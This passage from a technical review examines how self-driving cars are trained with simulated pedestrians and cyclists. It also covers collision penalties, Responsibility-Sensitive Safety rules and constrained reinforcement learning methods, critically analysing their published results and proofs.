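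Aryan and colleagues tested each combination of car and pedestrians on the same 500 episodes. The co-trained car reached its goal in 78% of them and hit someone in 14%. A car they trained alone, among scripted pedestrians who never wait, reached its goal in 65% and hit someone in 20%. The best hand-written driver reached its goal in 35% and hit someone in 33%, but it was a weak baseline because it steered for the goal at full throttle. For comparison, a car that accelerated and steered at random had a collision rate of 25%. They present the co-trained car's 14% as a relative improvement under deliberately difficult conditions, not as safe enough for the road.

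### What jaywalking explains

Jaywalking accounted for 13% of crossings and 62% of collisions, so a jaywalker was about 11 times as likely to be hit per crossing as someone on a crosswalk.

The car also drove faster near jaywalkers, averaging 8.1 m/s within 3 m of one, close to its top speed, compared with 5.4 m/s near people on crosswalks. On average, it started to brake 3.4 seconds after a jaywalker entered the road. Someone walking at 1.5 m/s covers about 5 m in that time. Aryan and colleagues take the speed gap as a measure of surprise. Some of the gap may be due to location, since crosswalks tend to be near junctions, where a car has to slow down for turns anyway.

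The 62% share of collisions that involve jaywalkers is a poor guide to how many collisions the car would avoid without them. When Aryan and colleagues removed jaywalking altogether, the collision rate fell only from 16% to 15%. (The starting point here is 16%, not 14%, which matches the co-trained car's result among pedestrians who never wait.) If jaywalking were the main cause of the collisions, moving everyone to the crosswalks, where the risk is lower, should have cut the rate to roughly 7%. At a jaywalking rate of 30% the collision rate was 18%, and at 50% it was 28%. Something else about the car's driving must account for most of the 15% that remains without jaywalking.

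Conventional driving software also struggles with people who cross away from crosswalks. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) tested the open-source system Autoware.Universe in 14 basic simulated scenarios. The system failed eight, including one where a person crosses without a crosswalk. It braked too late and too weakly.

### Taking apart the 30% reduction

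Aryan and colleagues report that co-training reduced collisions by 30%, from 20% to 14%, but that comparison changes both the car and the pedestrians. They also tested each car among each kind of pedestrian, which Trumpp and colleagues did not do. The table gives collision rates, with goal rates in brackets.

| Car | Pedestrians who never wait | Co-trained pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Trained alone | 20% (65%) | 16% (65%) |
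| Co-trained | 16% (76%) | 14% (78%) |

If the pedestrians never wait, replacing the old car with a better one reduces collisions from 20% to 16%. Keeping the old car and replacing the pedestrians with more patient ones gives the same reduction. Making both changes reduces collisions to 14%. Averaged over the two possible orders of the changes, each change accounts for 3 of the 6 percentage points.

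A manufacturer can change only the car, so the fall from 20% to 16% is the more relevant result. Over 500 episodes, that is 80 collisions instead of 100. If the runs were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.4 points, and the 4-point fall would be about 1.6 standard errors, below the usual threshold of two for ruling out chance. But both cars faced the same 500 starting situations, so the runs are not quite independent. If 40 of the episodes ended in a collision for both cars, for instance, the difference would be 2.0 standard errors. The published totals do not include this overlap. They also give only one figure for each combination, so it is unclear how much the result would vary if someone trained the same car again.

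The co-trained car's advantage in reaching its goal is much clearer. Among pedestrians who never wait, it succeeded in 76% of episodes compared with 65%, a difference of nearly four standard errors.

It is surprising that the car trained alone did worse in this comparison, because it had trained among pedestrians who never wait and the co-trained car had not. A well-trained specialist should do at least as well in those conditions. Perhaps the co-trained pedestrians gave the other car more useful practice, for example by letting it reach its goal more often early in training. Or the training of the single car may have gone less well, as seems to have happened with Yan and Liu's single-agent baseline at the ramp. Training that car for longer would help to distinguish between these explanations.

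### Pedestrians who learn to yield

The co-trained pedestrians wait partly because they are rewarded for it, although Aryan and colleagues describe the waiting as emergent cooperation. A pedestrian walking at 1.5 m/s covers 0.15 m in a tenth of a second and earns 0.3 points for it. If the waiting bonus applies at every step, standing still in front of a fast car earns just as much, and the pedestrian can still collect the points for walking later.

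Pedestrians could also learn to yield without a bonus, because waiting for the car is one of the equilibria of the merge game. Training can just as easily settle on the opposite convention, in which the car waits for the pedestrian. Roughly this happened in Trumpp and colleagues' work at high noise.

A simulated pedestrian who learns to yield can make the car look safer without any change in its driving. In the top row of the table, the same car with the same weights goes from 20% to 16%. If training continues, the car can also learn that pedestrians keep out of its way when it approaches fast. Like the leader in the merge, it would then be relying on others to look. This is safe in training, where pedestrians reliably notice the car and wait, but risky on a real street with children, drunk people and people looking at their phones.

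Aryan and colleagues' co-trained car does not seem to have become dependent in this way, since its collision rate rose by only 2 points, less than one standard error, when the pedestrians stopped waiting. Finding this out required the swap, and a paper that reports only the bottom-right cell of such a table gives little information about the car. Testing against pedestrians who never yield is an easy precaution, and testing against adversarial pedestrians is a harsher one.

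### Cyclists

There is much less research on cyclists as learning agents than on pedestrians. Most of it deals with how a bicycle moves or how a car should pass one, and very little involves training a cyclist and a car together. *Cyclists’ interactions with professional and non-professional drivers*, which applies game theory to recorded encounters, notes that only a few studies have modelled cyclists meeting motor vehicles at intersections.

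Realistic models of even basic cyclist movement are recent. Ostendorf, Garlichs and Wolf (2025) point out in *Enhancing Car-Following Models with Bike Dynamics for Improved Traffic Simulation* that SUMO, a widely used traffic simulator, could represent a cyclist only as a slow car or a fast pedestrian. They built a replacement from some 34,000 rides that cyclists recorded on their phones. Average speed while moving was 5.3 m/s, and median acceleration ranged from 0.34 m/s² for slow riders to 0.51 m/s² for fast ones. The new model draws each cyclist's acceleration and braking from these measurements. It covers only movement along the lane, and the simulated cyclist follows a formula instead of learning.

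Sideways movement matters more in an emergency, and a bicycle moves sideways differently from a car or a pedestrian. To turn left, a rider first countersteers, steering briefly to the right so that the bicycle begins to fall to the left, and then steers into the fall. Konrad, Happee and colleagues measured this in ten cyclists following lights that changed without warning (*Stochastic Control Behavior of the Balancing Rider for Cycling Safety*, 2025). The riders' heading began to change in the intended direction about 0.7 seconds after they started to countersteer. At 11 km/h, a bicycle travels about 2 m in that time.

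Konrad and colleagues then simulated cyclists swerving round an obstacle, once with a model that has to balance and once with a simple moving point. The point turned sooner, and its median time-to-collision at the closest moment differed from the balancing model's by about 0.4 seconds. That is a large error, given that *AgentDrive* sets its near-miss threshold at 1 second. A car trained among cyclists that move like points would learn that cyclists can dodge at the last moment. *Essential Bicycle Dynamics for Microscopic Traffic Simulation* combines balance with social forces, so its cyclists react to others and still have to stay upright, but they do not learn either.

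*SHRED*, from October 2026, trains cyclists by self-play alongside cars and pedestrians. Its pedestrians can turn on the spot, while its cyclists follow a kinematic bicycle model. Despite its name, this model is also a standard simplification for cars, and Aryan and colleagues use it for theirs. It reflects the fact that a bicycle cannot move sideways, but such models normally leave out leaning and countersteering.

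*Development of a multi-agent based simulation model for cyclist-pedestrian interactions*, a 2021 thesis by Mah'd Alsaleh, is the work closest to the pedestrian games, though it includes no cars. Alsaleh models cyclists and pedestrians in shared spaces in Vancouver and New York as players in a Markov game. He uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer rewards that would explain their recorded movements, then trains agents on those rewards, which avoids the arbitrary bonuses of hand-written ones. Treating both road users as strategic predicted their evasive actions significantly better than modelling each one alone. The inferred rewards may not carry over to a cyclist beside a lorry, who has far more to lose.

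*A Geometry-Informed Computer Vision Method for Detecting and Examining Overtaking Vehicles* (2026) notes that overtaking accounts for a disproportionate share of severe injuries to cyclists. Instrumented bicycles have recorded many passes closer than the recommended distance, but researchers have had to find each pass by watching the video frame by frame, which limits how much data a model can learn from.

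In *Interacting safely with cyclists using Hamilton-Jacobi reachability and reinforcement learning*, a manuscript completed in 2020, Noronha and Oh (2026) train a car to pass a cyclist. For each gap, closing speed and sideways distance, their program calculates how close the car will come to a collision if the car reacts as well as possible and the cyclist as badly as possible. The result becomes part of the car's reward. The cyclist is modelled as a disturbance within assumed limits and does not learn. Noronha and Oh narrow those limits with a model of the cyclist's comfort, but the labels for that model come from the same safety calculation and partly from invented situations, not from asking cyclists.

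On 60 recorded encounters, the trained car spent 31.6% of its time in potentially unsafe states and took 233 seconds in total, while the human drivers spent 39.0% of their time in such states and took 253 seconds. Neither the car nor the human drivers had any collisions, so the test provides little evidence about crashes. The test also used the same definition of "unsafe" that the car was trained on. The study excluded cyclists on the right side of the road, where people normally ride in Michigan, the source of the data.

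Practical work on dooring, where someone opens the door of a parked car into a cyclist's path, has focused on the parked car. Since 2023, the safety-rating body Euro NCAP has given points for systems that detect an approaching cyclist. According to its *Cyclist Dooring Prevention*, a car earns some points for informing or warning the occupants and the most for keeping the door shut until the cyclist has passed. An automated car driving past has to deal with a cyclist who may swerve into its lane to avoid the door. To train for this, it would need simulated cyclists who balance, watch for doors and sometimes notice them too late. None of the cyclist models above combines all three.

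## Collision penalties and fixed safety rules

More realistic cyclists and pedestrians would improve the car's training, but how strongly it learns to avoid them depends on its reward. The simplest approach is to subtract points for every collision, as the self-play systems above do. In 2016, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argued that this cannot make accidents rare enough for public roads, because a penalty large enough to do so makes learning too noisy to succeed.

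### How large the penalty has to be

Suppose a car is learning to overtake. A drive without an accident earns a reward between −1 and 1, depending on whether the car gets past and how smoothly. A drive with an accident earns −r, so accidents in a fraction p of drives lower the average reward by p × r. Suppose a reckless policy's extra overtakes raise its average reward by 0.01, but it has one extra accident per million drives. With r = 1,000, the extra accidents lower its average reward by only 0.001, so training favours the reckless policy.

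To keep the accident rate below p, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore require r to be far larger than 1/p. This has a side effect on the variance of the total reward, which measures how widely the reward scatters around its average. They prove that the variance is at least

pr² − (pr + 1 − p)²

which is roughly pr² when accidents are rare and the penalty is this large. With p = 10⁻⁹ and r = 10¹⁰, accidents cost 10 points per drive on average, enough to outweigh anything the car could gain by risking them. The variance is about 10⁻⁹ × 10²⁰ = 10¹¹. That is a standard deviation of some 316,000 points, although all but one drive in a billion score between −1 and 1.

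Averaging over many drives reduces the noise, but estimating the policy's average reward to within about one point would take about 10¹¹ drives. A billion drives contain one accident on average, and 37% of batches that size contain none, so the policy learns nothing about accidents from them. A batch with one accident causes a large update away from everything the car did on that drive, including actions that had nothing to do with the crash. Subtracting a critic's prediction of the reward helps little because the critic has to learn from the same rare accidents.

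The requirement that the collision penalty r far exceed 1/p, where p is the probability of an accident, is conservative, since the expected penalty only has to exceed the reward gained by taking the risk. If reckless driving gains 0.01 points and adds one accident per billion drives, a penalty of 10⁷ points cancels this gain, and the variance of the reward is then 10⁵. Gigaflow's cautious agents very rarely hit one another even though the penalty for a crash at 10 m/s was only 4 points, probably because they lost very little reward by braking in time.

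### More simulated hours

Large-scale simulation relieves the shortage of accidents to learn from. Gigaflow's training run covered about 83 million hours of driving. Charraut, Jaeger and colleagues, in *Announcing OpenGigaflow*, describe an open reproduction that runs 10.5 million agent steps a second on eight GPUs. If each step covers 0.3 seconds, as in Gigaflow, it simulates a billion hours of driving in about 13 days. Mobileye, where Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues developed their approach, claims a higher speed. Its chief executive, Amnon Shashua, says it can reach "a billion training hours overnight" (quoted in Schwiger, 2026, *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems*). At a rate of one accident per billion hours, a night of training would include about one accident.

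A simulator can also make a known hazard more common. If a dangerous cut-in occurs in one simulated drive in a hundred instead of one in a million, the policy trains on it 10,000 times as often, and a much smaller collision penalty is enough.

More training does not change what the policy maximises, however. *Driving The Long Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) gives the example of a motorcyclist who has fallen and is lying in the road. If such scenes occur with a tiny probability p and a system fails in every one, the failures add only about p to its average loss. Correcting them would therefore barely reduce the loss, even though the system would fail in the same way at the next such scene.

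Mobileye's companion post, *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, argues that learning rare cases is slower than one might expect. It analyses a small network that learns from labelled examples, most of which have more than one right answer. The number of training steps needed to learn a rare case grows as 1/p², where p is the case's frequency, so a case that is ten times rarer takes a hundred times as many steps. Between appearances of the rare case, the ambiguous common ones keep shifting the weights at random. The result does not carry over directly to policy-gradient training, and Mobileye has a commercial interest in showing that scale alone is not enough.

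They propose minimising the loss on the worst kind of scene instead of the average loss. An AI agent called Meteor looks for types of scene where a model fails repeatedly, then finds or generates variations of those scenes for the model to train on. Training therefore addresses only the failures that Meteor discovers.

The simulator can also be wrong about how people behave. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, imagine a simulator that correctly predicts one policy's accident rate. A new policy then occasionally makes an odd manoeuvre that confuses human drivers and causes a crash. The simulator can miss this crash because nobody had reason to model how people react to that manoeuvre. This is a problem for reinforcement learning, where every update produces a new policy.

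### Learned goals and an unlearned planner

The 2016 solution was to stop relying on the reward for safety. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues split the driving policy in two. A learned part chooses goals, which they call Desires, and a fixed planner looks for a path that serves those goals without breaking hard constraints. The goals are

- a target speed
- a position across the road, either in the middle of a lane or on the line between two
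- for each other vehicle, whether to give way to it, go ahead of it or keep clear of it.

The planner considers paths made of ten points covering the next second, and each goal adds a penalty. For example, if the goal is to give way, the car should reach the point where the paths cross at least 0.5 seconds after the other vehicle. A path that gets there 0.2 seconds before the other vehicle misses that target by 0.7 seconds, so its penalty is 0.7. The planner can accept a larger penalty for one goal to reduce the penalty for another, but every path must stay on the road and keep clear of where the planner predicts other vehicles will be at about that time. If the learned part wrongly chooses to go first, the planner still gives the car only a path that keeps clear of the other vehicle.

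The learned part no longer needs an enormous accident penalty, so its rewards can stay within a narrow range. (Constrained optimisation takes a different route and keeps the safety limit inside the learning problem.)

The protection depends on accurate predictions of where other vehicles will go, and in this version it extends only one second ahead. At 16 m/s, the speed in the paper's example, a car braking at 8 m/s² needs two seconds and 16 m to stop. A path can therefore be clear for one second and still bring the car too close to a stationary lorry to avoid hitting it.

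Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues demonstrated the method on a double merge, where cars enter a shared stretch of road from the left and the right and some on each side have to cross to the other. The learned part first decides whether to change lanes, and if so whether to go, wait, or push in by moving onto the lane line. It then picks a change of speed and a label for each nearby vehicle. An attempt lasts about 25 seconds, or 250 time steps, but once the car has committed to a lane change, it can learn the labels from stretches of two or three seconds, which makes the gradient less noisy.

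The networks began by imitating human drivers and then trained by self-play. The researchers divided the cars into two sets and let one set learn while the other kept its policy fixed. They then swapped roles and continued for ten rounds. Keeping one set fixed limits non-stationarity during a round.

The researchers call the double-merge experiment "a demonstration rather than a reproducible experiment", since it used proprietary software and data. They published videos of the results but no collision counts or comparison with a policy trained on a large penalty. The variance argument therefore depends on its mathematics, and the double merge only illustrates the alternative to a large penalty.

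### A distance that allows for a full stop

The 2017 paper replaced the one-second check with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules meant to express the legal duty to take reasonable care. A car must not hit anyone from behind, cut in recklessly or insist on its right of way. It must take care where its view is limited, and it must avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another.

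The rule against hitting someone from behind gives a formula for the gap between two cars. The formula covers the worst case, in which the front car brakes as hard as the rules assume it can while the rear car is still accelerating.

1. The rear car takes ρ seconds to respond. If it accelerates at a during that time, it covers vᵣρ + ½aρ² and reaches a speed of vᵣ + aρ.
2. It then brakes at a rate of at least b, and needs at most another (vᵣ + aρ)² / 2b to stop.
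3. The front car, braking at no more than B, travels at least v_f² / 2B before it stops.

The gap has to make up the difference:

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B

If the result is negative, the required gap is zero. For example, suppose two cars are travelling at 20 m/s, with a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of 3 m/s², and braking of 4 m/s² for the rear car and 8 m/s² for the front one. The required gap is 10 + 0.4 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43 m, slightly more than the 40 m given by the two-second rule of thumb. Most of the gap comes from the difference in braking. If the rear car could also count on braking at 8 m/s², about 14 m would be enough.

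When the gap falls below d, the situation counts as dangerous. The rear car has ρ seconds to respond and must then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that the rear car never hits the car in front. Each dangerous period starts from a safe gap, which leaves enough room for the required braking to prevent a collision. The period ends when the gap is safe again or the rear car has stopped. A stopped car may not move off until the gap is safe, so the next dangerous period also starts from a safe gap.

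The car applies the rules to each road user separately and obeys the strictest limit that results. This works because the rules never require a car to speed up to get away from a tailgater, which could conflict with braking for the car ahead. With thirty other road users, the car makes thirty checks instead of searching through their joint actions.

### Priority, pedestrians and blocked views

Under RSS, the main-road car at a merge may drive on, and the ramp car must be able to stop before it enters the main road. This rule selects one of the two equilibria in the merge game, the convention that the Tartu policy failed to learn. RSS also covers drivers who ignore the convention. A car with a green light must still brake for one that is stuck in the junction, if it has room to brake.

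The same formulas apply to pedestrians, with different parameters. A person standing in a residential street might set off in any direction. With a response time of 0.5 seconds, and acceleration and braking of 2 m/s², they could cover 50 cm before stopping, so the car must always be able to stop outside a circle of that radius around them. For someone running at 10 km/h, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give a distance of about 15 m, but their stated parameters yield only about 5 m.

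These examples assume that the pedestrian has priority. Where the car has priority, RSS protects the pedestrian much less. If a pedestrian is waiting at a red light, the car may assume that they will stay on the pavement, so it may pass at normal speed. At 50 km/h, with the response and braking figures from the following example, the car needs about 37 m to stop. If the pedestrian steps out 15 m ahead, the car must do what it can to avoid them, but it is not responsible if it hits them. A car could therefore hit pedestrians while following every rule and causing no accidents as RSS defines them.

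Where something blocks its view, the car has to plan for the worst behaviour it can reasonably expect from a hidden road user. It may ignore the possibility of a hidden car travelling implausibly fast, since otherwise it could never pull out past the corner of a building. It may also assume that a child behind a parked car will not dash into its path. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, point out that a city would be in permanent gridlock if cars treated every parked vehicle as hiding such a child. They suggest adjusting the assumption to the circumstances. The car might expect few children at night and more when some are playing nearby, and slow to a crawl when a ball rolls into the street. This seems sensible, but it brings back the probabilities that RSS was supposed to keep out of the safety check.

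Another blind spot is the road ahead of the vehicle in front, which may swerve at the last moment and reveal a stationary car. At 30 m/s, even a car that brakes at 10 m/s² would have to stay 45 m back to be sure of stopping in time. RSS instead lets the car assume that the driver in front is also keeping a safe distance. If that driver is not, the car may hit the stationary one, and under RSS neither of the two is clearly responsible.

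### Ice, strong brakes and drivers who break the rules

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) guarantees that nobody collides if all road users follow its rules. The introduction *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) describes these rules as contracts between road users and acknowledges that safety is often unachievable when others break them. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) calls it unrealistic to expect every driver to follow the rules exactly, though it finds RSS useful for deciding who was responsible.

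Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that no car can guarantee its own safety, because a car boxed in on a motorway cannot stop its neighbours from driving into it. It could rule that out only by staying parked. They promise instead that the car will never cause an accident. The value of this promise varies with the situation. When the car is following another, the promise requires only that the driver in front not reverse or brake harder than an assumed limit, B, whereas at a crossing it requires the pedestrian to wait.

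Even the limit on braking is uncertain. Koopman and colleagues note that the rear car cannot determine what the front car's brakes and tyres can do, and that better tyres or a stronger driver can raise the limit. Setting B very high would cover every case, but the car would then have to treat everyone ahead as already stationary, which would increase the gap in the example above from 43 m to 68 m.

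Koopman and colleagues also found that the formula can give too short a distance, because it compares only where the two vehicles stop. Suppose a car at 30 m/s is closing on a lorry at 20 m/s, and the car brakes at 8 m/s² and the lorry at 4 m/s². Leaving out the response time, the formula gives a minimum distance of 6.25 m. But the car gains 12.5 m on the lorry in the 2.5 seconds before both slow to 10 m/s. If it started 6.25 m behind, it would hit the lorry while both were braking, even though the formula has it stopping just behind the lorry. The original proof avoids this by assuming that the rear car has the weaker brakes. Koopman and colleagues extend the formula to cases where the rear car has the stronger brakes.

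Road conditions are harder to deal with. At 25 m/s, a car on ice that can brake at no more than a tenth of the acceleration of gravity needs a gap of over 600 m, compared with typically about 40 m on a good surface. Using a single worst-case value for all conditions would make the car useless on a dry day. Koopman and colleagues therefore divide road conditions into many narrow ranges, each with its own parameters and its own proof. The car may still misidentify the range it is in, and if it fails to notice a patch of ice, the proof no longer holds. This criticism comes from a sympathetic source, since Intel, which then owned Mobileye, funded the work and employed one of its three authors.

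Whether the distances RSS requires are too long is partly a political question. *ScenePilot* (2026) calls them "intentionally conservative", though it still builds on RSS to generate dangerous test scenes. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) defends the adjustable parameters as how a society balances safety against usefulness, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set them. That is reasonable, but it means "safe under RSS" has no fixed meaning until someone specifies the parameter values.

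*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) objects that RSS describes motion in equations but does not state its rules in a formal logic, so nobody can systematically derive what they imply. The paper restates the rules in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission.

### PlusAI's Guardrails

Current industrial systems still use both parts of the 2016 design. Mobileye trains its driving policy by self-play among simulated cars, pedestrians and buses, and says that a separate, faster system handles the safety layer.

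*Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, published in March 2026 by the self-driving truck developer PlusAI, gives a fuller description. The company's simulated drivers pursue their own goals on motorways and local streets, and some drive heavy trucks. To create conflicts, the developers might order 60% of them to change lanes at once. PlusAI's driving system, SuperDrive, learns from this traffic and from more than 7 million miles of human driving. On the road, its planner proposes several paths. A layer called Guardrails screens them with collision checks and other basic constraints, and the truck takes the best path that passes. PlusAI says that even the smartest learning system "isn't a safety case on its own".

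In the 2016 design, the fixed planner built the path itself. Guardrails only chooses among paths that the truck's planner proposes, so if all of them are dangerous, it cannot help unless the truck has a fallback such as emergency braking. PlusAI does not describe a fallback or explain how the collision checks predict what other drivers will do. Synthesised shields and control barrier functions instead derive the permitted actions from an explicit model.

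PlusAI also claims that SuperDrive's safety is moving beyond human capability, but it reports no test results and no figures for how often Guardrails rejects a path. Frequent rejections would mean that self-play had left the planner prone to choosing dangerous paths. In September 2026, Heavy Duty Trucking's *PlusAI Going Public to Fund Autonomous Truck Launch* (2026) reported that the company was still working towards a launch in 2027, so there is also no commercial record to check the claim against.

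## Safety limits inside the learning problem

A designer who relies on a collision penalty has to guess how large it should be. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer instead sets a limit on collisions, which the program counts separately from the reward. The training algorithm then works out how heavily to penalise collisions to stay within that limit.

With several agents, the model is a constrained Markov game. It gives each agent i a cost cᵢ and a limit dᵢ in addition to its reward. The agent's problem is then to

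maximise Jᵢ(π) subject to Cᵢ(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ cᵢ(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ dᵢ

For a car, the cost might be 1 at the moment of a collision and 0 otherwise. A set of policies is feasible if it keeps within every limit. At a Nash equilibrium of such a game, no agent can gain by switching to another policy that still respects the limits. Gu, Kuba and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation*, study a narrower version in which each agent has its own cost limits but all share one reward. A shared reward suits a fleet better than it suits a driver and a cyclist, who have separate goals.

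### A penalty that adjusts itself

The most widely used technique is the Lagrangian method, which combines reward and cost in one expression:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ · (C(π) − d)

The multiplier λ is never negative and acts as the price of a collision. Training repeats three steps.

1. The current policy drives a batch of episodes, and the program records rewards and costs.
2. The policy learns from the penalised reward r − λc. In PPO, the program subtracts λ times the cost advantage from the reward advantage.
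3. The program compares the average cost with the limit and sets λ ← max(0, λ + α · (C − d)), where α is a step size.

Suppose the limit is 0.01 collisions per episode, the policy collides in 5% of episodes, the multiplier λ is 2 and its step size α is 50. The multiplier then rises by 50 × (0.05 − 0.01) = 2, to 4. If collisions later fall to 0.5%, it drops by 0.25, and the policy can take slightly more risk. MAPPO-Lagrangian, one of two algorithms that Gu and colleagues introduced, applies this method to several agents.

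The multiplier reacts only after the cost has changed, so it tends to overshoot. In *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025) say that Lagrangian methods tend to oscillate and break their limits. Their alternative gives the policy a small bonus for staying inside the limit, and the bonus turns smoothly into a penalty as the cost exceeds it. This worked well on simulated robots, but they report only the total reward for their test with several cars, so that test provides no evidence about collisions.

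The variance argument from the previous section also applies here. With a limit of one collision per million episodes and batches of 1,000, a policy exactly at the limit has no collision in 99.9% of batches, and λ drifts down. In a batch with one collision, the estimated rate is a thousand times the limit, and λ jumps. Automatic tuning therefore works much better for a limit of 0.01 per episode than for the limits needed on roads. If an episode covers 1 km, matching the American rate of one police-reported crash per 829,000 km requires a limit of about 1.2 per million episodes.

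Setting the limit to zero does not help, because the cost can never be below zero and so the multiplier λ can never fall. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a zero limit and caps the multiplier. Once λ reaches the cap, it acts as a fixed penalty that someone had to choose.

### What a budget of 0.01 permits

If each crash has a cost of 1, a limit of 0.01 on expected cost per episode allows a policy to crash once in every hundred episodes. When taking risks earns reward, training can push the crash rate up to that limit.

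Agents trained under a collision limit can learn to collide about as often as the limit allows. Alatur, Ramponi and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games*, trained two agents to reach the same target on a four-by-four grid. The agents collided if they entered the same square on the way, and the limit was 0.1 collisions per episode. They started with a policy that never collided and learned one that collided about 10% of the time. Du, Gou and Cai (2025), in *Scalable Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent System*, trained agents with limits of one and six collisions per episode, and in both cases the average number of collisions settled near the limit.

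The average can also hide a high risk in rare situations. Suppose a child runs into the road in one episode in a hundred. A policy that hits the child every time but has no other crashes still meets the limit of 0.01.

Discounting loosens the limit further. With *TerraTransfer++*'s discounting, a policy that crashes thirty seconds into one out of every five episodes satisfies a limit of 0.01. Alatur and colleagues avoid this by summing undiscounted costs over a fixed number of steps.

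### MACPO and the size of a safe step

Gu and colleagues' other algorithm, Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation (MACPO), is designed to keep the policy within the safety limits throughout training. It is a trust-region method, so it explicitly limits how far each update can move the policy, whereas PPO only removes the incentive for large changes.

The agents update one at a time in random order. Each looks for the policy that most improves the shared reward, given the changes that earlier agents have just made, while its predicted cost stays below its limit. Gu and colleagues prove that in the exact version of this procedure, the reward never falls and every new set of policies meets every limit. The proof uses a bound on each agent's cost:

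new cost ≤ old cost + predicted change + ν · (sum of all agents' policy changes)

Here each policy change is the KL divergence between the old and new policies in the state where they differ most. The constant ν is 4γ/(1 − γ)² times the largest cost advantage.

With γ = 0.99 and a largest cost advantage of 1, the constant ν is about 39,600. If an agent's cost is 0.01 below its limit and the predicted change in cost is zero, the policy changes of all agents together can be at most 0.00000025. An agent that waits half the time could shift to waiting about 50.04% of the time. Training under the exact guarantee would therefore take an impractical number of updates.

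The version for neural networks therefore uses the average policy change instead of the largest and replaces the cost constraint with a straight-line approximation. If these shortcuts produce a policy that breaks the limit, the agent takes a recovery step that only reduces cost. In their own tests on simulated robots, Gu and colleagues found that both MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian reached costs at or near zero, even from unsafe starting policies. MACPO's cost fell more steadily, while MAPPO-Lagrangian generally earned more reward.

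MACPO did much worse in a later test by other researchers, in which three agents had to push a package past an obstacle (*SafeDiSTL*, Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026). With MACPO, the package never reached its goal and avoided the obstacle in only 9% of episodes, compared with 10% for training without any constraint and 33% for MAPPO-Lagrangian. The task may have suited MACPO badly, but the result shows that the approximations may remove most of the theorem's protection.

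### Limits in every state

A stricter kind of limit applies at every time step. For example, the car might always have to stay at least a set distance from every pedestrian. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that an agent can meet an ordinary limit on total cost and still break the rule at some steps.

One way to train with such limits is to replace the single multiplier with a function λ(s) that gives each state its own multiplier. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), which presents a method for planning a car's motion, describes this function as a map of danger. The multiplier is zero where the car is safe, finite on the boundary, and infinite where no action can keep the car within the limit, such as when it is travelling at 50 km/h with a child 5 m ahead. No penalty can help in such a state,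 so the policy has to avoid reaching it, which depends on predicting what pedestrians will do. A neural network has to estimate λ(s), and its estimates will probably be least accurate in dangerous states that are rare in training.

*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) notes that engineers often enforce such limits with a separate mechanism that checks actions as the car drives. Within the learning problem, the designer can instead end the episode at any violation and apply a heavy penalty, but then faces the problem of choosing the penalty again.

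Risk measures are a compromise that gives more weight to the worst outcomes. The best known is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost over the worst fraction of episodes. Suppose one policy has a serious crash with a cost of 10 in one of every hundred episodes, and another has a scrape with a cost of 1 in ten of every hundred. Both average 0.1 per episode. Over the worst 5% of episodes, however, the first averages 2 and the second 1, so a CVaR limit of 1.5 rules out only the first.

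A CVaR limit helps only if the cost reflects severity. If every collision costs 1, a policy that crashes in 1% of episodes has a CVaR of 0.2 over the worst 5%. For crash rates below 5%, the CVaR is 20 times the average cost, so a CVaR limit is equivalent to a limit on average cost.

### Zheng and Gu's leader and follower

*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Bilevel Optimization in Autonomous Driving* (Zheng and Gu, 2024) requires both cars in a Stackelberg game, the leader and the follower, to keep their estimated future cost below a limit.

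The paper presents two algorithms. Constrained Stackelberg Q-learning is for cars with a short list of actions, such as changing lane or speeding up. With two cars and five actions each, the program checks all 25 combinations at each step. CS-MADDPG handles continuous steering and throttle with neural networks. The follower's network receives the leader's action as an input, and the leader's training accounts for how the follower will respond. Each car has its own multiplier, which changes more slowly than its policy.

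The convergence proof covers only the first algorithm, with two agents, and makes four assumptions:

- Training tries every action in every state infinitely often.
- The learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace.
- Each agent has at least one safe action in every state.
- The equilibrium gives the leader at least as much as any other safe combination of actions.

The third assumption fails for the car with a child 5 m ahead. The fourth holds in the merge game from earlier, where the leader goes first and gets its best possible payoff. It fails whenever the follower's self-interested reply lowers the leader's payoff. The theorem lists only the first three assumptions, but its proof uses the fourth. The proof also assumes the set of safe actions is fixed, but the algorithm has to learn it.

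The tests use highway-env, a simple driving simulator, and each involves two cars. In the merge, the leader drives on the main road and the follower has to join from a side road with an obstacle at its end. The first car to finish earns 10 points and the second earns 5. After training settled, constrained Q-learning had no collisions, while Bi-AC, a leader-follower method without safety limits, collided in about 10% of episodes. Results at a roundabout were similar. CS-MADDPG earned about the same reward as MACPO at an intersection without traffic lights and was slightly safer, and on a two-lane racetrack it earned several times as much reward as the other methods.

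Zheng and Gu suggest that the follower did well on the racetrack because it knew what the leader was about to do and could react sooner. Connected cars could share that information, but human drivers do not signal each steering movement in advance. The tests therefore support the method for cooperating cars but provide little evidence about how it would perform in a single automated car among people.

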